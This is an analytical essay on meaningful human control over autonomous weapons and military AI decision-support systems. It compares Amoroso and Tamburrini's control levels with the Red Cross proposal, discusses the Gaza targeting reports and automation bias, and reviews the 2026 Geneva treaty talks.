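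Harpy NG attacks only radars but chooses among them without its operator. The AIV/CAVV treated the earlier Harpy as the standard example of a weapon with nobody in the narrow loop, and held that a careful decision to launch it could still count as meaningful control. Under the scheme, Harpy NG's long flight favours L1 or L2, so a person would have to pick each radar. When it flies over an empty sea, the guidelines conflict, because structured surroundings favour L3 but loitering favours stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say which should prevail, so states would have to decide.

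Brimstone is harder to classify than most fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target that a person has already selected and so fall under L1. Amoroso and Tamburrini also assign L1 to a salvo of missiles that divide up a specific line of tanks, because the person who launched them chose the whole line. When Brimstone searches a designated area, the crew choose only the area and the kind of target. Unlike Harpy NG, it cannot loiter, so the crew must believe that the area contains targets or they would waste the missile. Their decision comes close to choosing a target, but the missile still selects the vehicle. Because of this "missing link", Amoroso and Tamburrini advise against an exception for this mode, though they admit that the case is borderline.

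Amoroso and Tamburrini find support in the history of the Brimstone missile. An earlier version could only search for targets by itself, which was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target by laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that even the main users of such weapons dispute whether offensive autonomy is acceptable. The episode is weaker evidence about the law, since rules of engagement are orders for a particular campaign and can be stricter than the law. The air force also kept the autonomous mode. The change does support their view that one missile may need different levels of control in different places.

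### The Red Cross alternative

The Red Cross made its own proposal in May 2021. It was concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" (ICRC 2021). Peter Maurer, then its president, told states that new rules should clarify how existing law limits these weapons and add to that law, partly for ethical reasons.

The two-tier proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict all others. In the ICRC's 2026 version, these other weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, and only where there are no civilians. A treaty would also limit how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make. A person would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them.

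Amoroso and Tamburrini welcomed the Red Cross proposal as another differentiated policy, which in their terms requires L1 or L2 for attacks on people and L4 for attacks on objects. For them, the main difference from their own policy is how it treats a weapon that no specific rule mentions. Their default requires L1 or L2 for such a weapon, while the Red Cross proposal makes it lawful if it falls outside the two bans and respects the restrictions. Every autonomous weapon would still face limits, but much would depend on how strict states made them, since a limit on flight time could be ten minutes or nine hours.

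The gap has since widened. The 2026 version requires supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. An unsupervised weapon would operate at L5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude in nearly all cases. A Harpy NG over an empty sea might therefore be lawful under the Red Cross rules even if no one chose or approved its targets.

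### Problems with the default

If a treaty with the strict default came into force before states had agreed on any exceptions, Iron Dome would have to operate at L1 or L2, which Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves consider dangerous. States could avoid this by writing the first exceptions into the treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini seem to intend this, since they place the bridge rules in the treaty's section on the use of weapons. But any new kind of missile shield not covered by those rules would have to wait for a further agreement.

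In the 2021 version, states must find by consensus that a lower level of control is sufficient. If one objection is enough to prevent consensus, a hostile state could keep its rival's missile defences unlawful by refusing to agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose no voting rule that would prevent this. In 2019, they suggested that states might notify each other of the weapons they wished to exempt and explain which agreed exception applied. If each state could then classify its own weapons, exceptions would be harder to block but easier to abuse.

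The default also goes well beyond what Amoroso finds in existing law. His 2025 conditions for attacking unplanned targets in a desert or at sea amount roughly to L4. Under the scheme, such attacks would require L1 or L2 until states agreed otherwise, and the guidelines would never allow L4 for an offensive weapon. Present practice is also looser than the default, since the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene. A state may now use a weapon that passes its own legal review, but under the default it would need other states' agreement to relax control. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify this by the difficulty of predicting what these weapons will do, which is a reason to make new law but doesn't show that the duty already exists.

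Wood complains that leading advocates of meaningful human control often don't specify what it would look like in practice, and that some define it so strictly that it becomes a "ban in disguise". The five levels are largely specific enough to avoid the first problem, because an investigator can establish whether a person chose a target, approved it or could only veto it. Some terms are still vague, such as how orderly a "fully structured" place must be. The scheme also permits missile shields, which Wood fears stricter definitions would outlaw, but it openly bans nearly all weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

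Wood thinks such weapons can be under meaningful control if their users set suitable limits beforehand. He imagines an anti-tank weapon with sensors like Brimstone's, which can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. He adds that nobody controls an artillery shell or an anti-tank mine after release either, and few people think this makes them inherently unacceptable.

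Both sides agree that time matters. Wood wants more extensive precautions the longer a weapon operates before it strikes, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept L5 when the limits on time and space are tight enough. They disagree about how far to trust the people who set those limits. Wood assumes that states act in good faith, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is meant to restrain states that would exploit gaps in the rules.

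## Which systems new rules should cover, and in what legal form

Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default does not cover systems in which a machine proposes targets and a person approves them. These decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, but Amoroso has argued in his most recent work that they need meaningful human control too. States also disagree about whether new rules on any of these systems should be legally binding.

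### Control over machines that only advise

In the 2026 chapter on warfare at AI speed, Amoroso and colleagues note that a decision-support system leaves the final decision to a person, who may accept, change or reject its advice. But someone who lacks the time or information to judge the advice cannot act as a fail-safe, so their control is only nominal. The chapter examines time pressure in nuclear early warning, where the missile's flight time sets the limit, and in Gaza, where, according to press reports, commanders created the pressure themselves.

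A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that using AI in early warning would give leaders more of that time to decide. Supporters expect AI to process sensor data faster, but someone would still need time to check its output. A system that performs very well in tests can still report an attack that is not happening, and nobody can predict when it will. It may also make errors that no person would make, and it may be too opaque for anyone to see quickly why it raised the alarm.

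The following time budget is invented and assumes a flight of 25 minutes. All figures are in minutes.

| Step | Without AI | AI output trusted | AI output checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying the launch | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking the AI's output | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Briefing leaders and sending orders | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Time left to decide | 10 | 17 | 8 |

Here the AI saves seven minutes of analysis, so leaders gain time only if checking takes less than seven minutes. Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements, and leaders could gain time in practice, since analysts might confirm an alarm with an independent sensor in a minute or two. But the example shows why faster processing alone doesn't prove that leaders would have longer to decide.

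Leaders also need that time to judge whether using force would be necessary and proportionate, as the law of self-defence requires. It is also unclear whether a state may respond with force if it honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Lawyers have discussed this mostly in relation to cyberattacks, but Amoroso and colleagues find it more troubling where the response could be nuclear.

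### The reports from Gaza

The second case rests on investigations that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. They describe several Israeli systems, among them Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Amoroso and colleagues rely on three figures from these reports:

- Unnamed sources said that automation had raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The chapter does not tie this figure to a particular system.
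- One source said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.
- The 2024 report on Lavender put errors at about 10% of cases. Some of the people marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

An anonymous source also compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

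The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. The military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice, as the reports describe it, breaches the duty to take precautions, though they do not regard the higher output as unlawful in itself. They also argue that an army that knows about such an error rate accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack. They think this breaches the rules of distinction and proportionality, and that individuals could be guilty of war crimes. For this last point they cite a 2024 Italian article in which Amoroso examined decision-support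 systems and war crimes in light of a press investigation.

The word "certainty" matters because Amoroso holds that the International Criminal Court cannot punish someone for merely accepting a risk. In a single strike, a 10% error rate is a risk. Over 100 strikes, if the errors were independent and reviewers caught none of them, the chance of never attacking a wrong target would be less than 1 in 30,000, so the argument is stronger if a court considers the whole series of strikes rather than each one separately. It also depends on how well reviewers catch errors, since the 10% is the error rate of the system's output, not of the strikes that followed.

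### Automation bias and how to counter it

Amoroso and colleagues suspect that automation bias makes such reviews less effective, and they offer several explanations. One draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower, analytical thinking. Under time pressure, people tend to accept the first answer that fast thinking supplies, which is based on whatever information is in view. Reviewers can see the list of targets but have to search for reasons to doubt it. The machine's suggestion also acts as an anchor, so later judgements stay close to it.

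Other explanations are institutional. Subordinates copy superiors who approve targets readily. An operator will probably be blamed for wrongly overriding the machine, but can blame the machine after following its bad advice. Experiments in aviation and other time-critical work have found automation bias, but its role in Gaza is a hypothesis, since the authors cite no test of the reviewers there.

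Their standard for meaningful control adapts the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. People must be able to assess whether the system's inferences are true and to form a considered, well-informed judgement about its recommendations. They must also be able to estimate the likely effects of acting on the advice, and to filter what the system tells them. Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures to achieve this:

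- Designers should allow for the limits of human attention. The system should present its output in a form that people can interpret, slow the process down when the stakes are high, and warn users who are likely to be relying on it too much.
- Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design through to use.
- Training should teach users to question the machine and the marketing around it. It should also correct "selective adherence", the habit of following advice only when it confirms what one already believes.

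The authors think existing international law can already be read as requiring meaningful human control over these systems. The three measures are proposals for new rules and practices. They would do more to improve the reviewer's abilities than to reduce the pressure on the reviewer. A well-trained person with a clear display would still have little time to think if commanders kept rewarding volume. Only the design feature that slows decisions addresses that pressure directly, and the authors propose neither a minimum review time nor a limit on targets per reviewer.

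### When approval is not control

These findings expose a difficulty in the 2021 scheme, whose levels specify who takes the last step but not whether that person could realistically have decided otherwise. Someone who takes 20 seconds to approve a name that a program has selected formally meets L3, and someone who quickly picks names from a machine's list meets L2, which the strict default accepts for every weapon.

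The scheme's duties on training and explainable design help, but they do not limit the pace of work. The 2026 chapter does not revise the levels. A treaty could close the gap by requiring both L2 and L3 to meet the chapter's standard.

Italy's position has a similar weakness. In 2024 Italy told the United Nations that an autonomous weapon is lawful only if a human controls the final decision to apply force to a target that the system has selected. Amoroso points out that such a weapon is semi-autonomous. On a literal reading, a person who approved every target without examining it would satisfy the condition.

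Villar, a doctoral researcher at the University of Aberdeen, makes a more radical criticism in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. Villar objects that, in drawing this line, Anthropic seems to treat a human's authorisation as the main safeguard. She accepts software that only displays information for people to assess. But she argues that software that generates target profiles selects certain features as relevant and loses the context, so the operator cannot tell, for example, whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment.

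Amoroso and colleagues believe that better design, training and command can restore control, whereas Villar thinks that generating the profiles itself undermines human judgement. Her conclusion seems too strong for cases where the reviewer can open the underlying intelligence and has time to study it, which a 20-second review would not allow.

### One set of rules or two

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the arguments for and against regulating these two kinds of system separately. One reason for separate rules is that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Rules for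 the weapons therefore tend to limit where and for how long they operate, while rules for decision support would have to ensure that users can question and correct the output.

Decision-support systems also have more uses than autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons matter only during a mission, but decision-support software can help draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. The Geneva talks have a mandate for autonomous weapons. If states added decision support, they would have to cover only the few systems that most resemble weapons or take on a much larger subject.

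However, one machine can belong to both categories. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system decides. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Separate rules for the two categories might then contradict each other. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that states could justify a joint process, a separate one or no special process, and advise them to consider whether decision support needs its own process.

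Amoroso and colleagues want the same principle to apply to both kinds of system, but not necessarily through the same treaty. They would raise the issue in the review process of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and at the international summits on responsible military AI, and they suggest that states consider a binding treaty on military AI more generally. They therefore disagree with those who favour separate talks mostly about where to negotiate. Wherever states negotiate, a treaty that requires human approval will have to define approval, because otherwise a state could comply by adding a reviewer without giving that person time to review decisions.

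### A treaty or national weapons reviews

In 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini outlined a treaty requiring meaningful human control over all weapons. A general article would state the duty, and three further parts would cover control in use, training and control by design. The part on use would contain the strict default and the agreed exceptions. A state that wanted another exception would notify the other states, formulate it as a bridge rule and give its legal and ethical reasons. The states would decide on it together. The treaty would also provide for transparency and verification. It could become a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. If that proved impossible, willing states could negotiate the treaty elsewhere, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel mines.

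Many military powers preferred Switzerland's less ambitious proposal that states rely on strict national weapons reviews. This has practical advantages, since it builds on an existing duty and needs no new treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted that national reviewers could apply their scheme. They also praised the American directive of the time for setting different levels of control for different uses.

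They objected that each state would still write its own criteria and could change them. The same directive allowed senior officials to override its policy, so a weapon that failed an American review one year might pass the next. Two states could also reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, even if they shared good practices.

National reviews are an even weaker answer for decision-support software. Blanchard and Bruun note that it is unclear how far the duty to review new weapons applies to such software. The Red Cross argues that the duty applies if the software forms part of a weapon or influences how forces use one.

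By 2025 Amoroso thought the existing rules, if interpreted carefully, already formed a "reasonably satisfactory" framework, but he gave three reasons for a treaty. It could state plainly the duties that soldiers now have to infer from general principles. It could add new prohibitions, such as the ban on weapons that target people. It could also set up lasting arrangements for monitoring, transparency and peer review. Clear national instructions could do much of the first, but common new prohibitions and international monitoring require states to agree.

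### The Geneva draft and the 2026 review conference

The Group of Governmental Experts has been discussing a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair updates as the talks proceed. Amoroso found that the prohibitions in the May 2025 version only repeated undisputed rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and did not expressly ban autonomous weapons that target people. He thought more highly of its call for "contextually appropriate human judgment and control". The draft supported this with limits on targets, duration and area, and with automatic deactivation and oversight of self-learning.

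He mainly criticized the draft for not explaining what makes control appropriate. It left open whether a person need only plan the attack or must supervise the weapon, hold a veto or approve each target. To settle this, he recommended using the "what", "where" and "how" properties of the 2021 scheme. A weapon that searches a city for civilians taking part in the fighting would then need stricter control than one that intercepts missiles over a desert. However, he did not repeat the strict default. Without it, states would know which factors to discuss but have no rule for cases where they disagreed.

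In November 2026 the convention's member states held their seventh review conference in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal that year, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. The states agreed only to continue talks for two more years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules.

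The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, was more positive. It described the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, because states can draft an instrument without deciding what legal force it will have.

Support for binding rules was broad. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Amoroso had given a figure of 127 in 2025, but his included states outside the convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross had not used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its 2021 proposal, but in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the conference, it warned that states must act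 now to preserve such control over the use of force.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere, Reuters reported. Amoroso had already compared a treaty without the main military powers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has ratified and which may be little more than symbolic.

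### Military manuals as a second-best route

For the short and medium term, Amoroso suggested in 2025 that states write similar rules on autonomous weapons into their military manuals, ideally following the Red Cross approach. At the time, only the American manual had specific provisions on these weapons. Britain and Italy were updating theirs, and Amoroso sits on the Italian drafting commission. He hoped that similar rules across manuals would contribute to customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as legally required. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already relied on manuals as evidence of custom in 1995. The 2026 chapter recommends the same route for decision-support systems.

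A state can rewrite its own manual, a weakness that manuals share with national reviews. Agreement among states that already favour limits would also be little evidence of what the United States or Russia accept as law. But a state can change its manual without anyone else's consent, so while the Geneva talks continue it could, for instance, set a minimum time for checking each target that a machine recommends.
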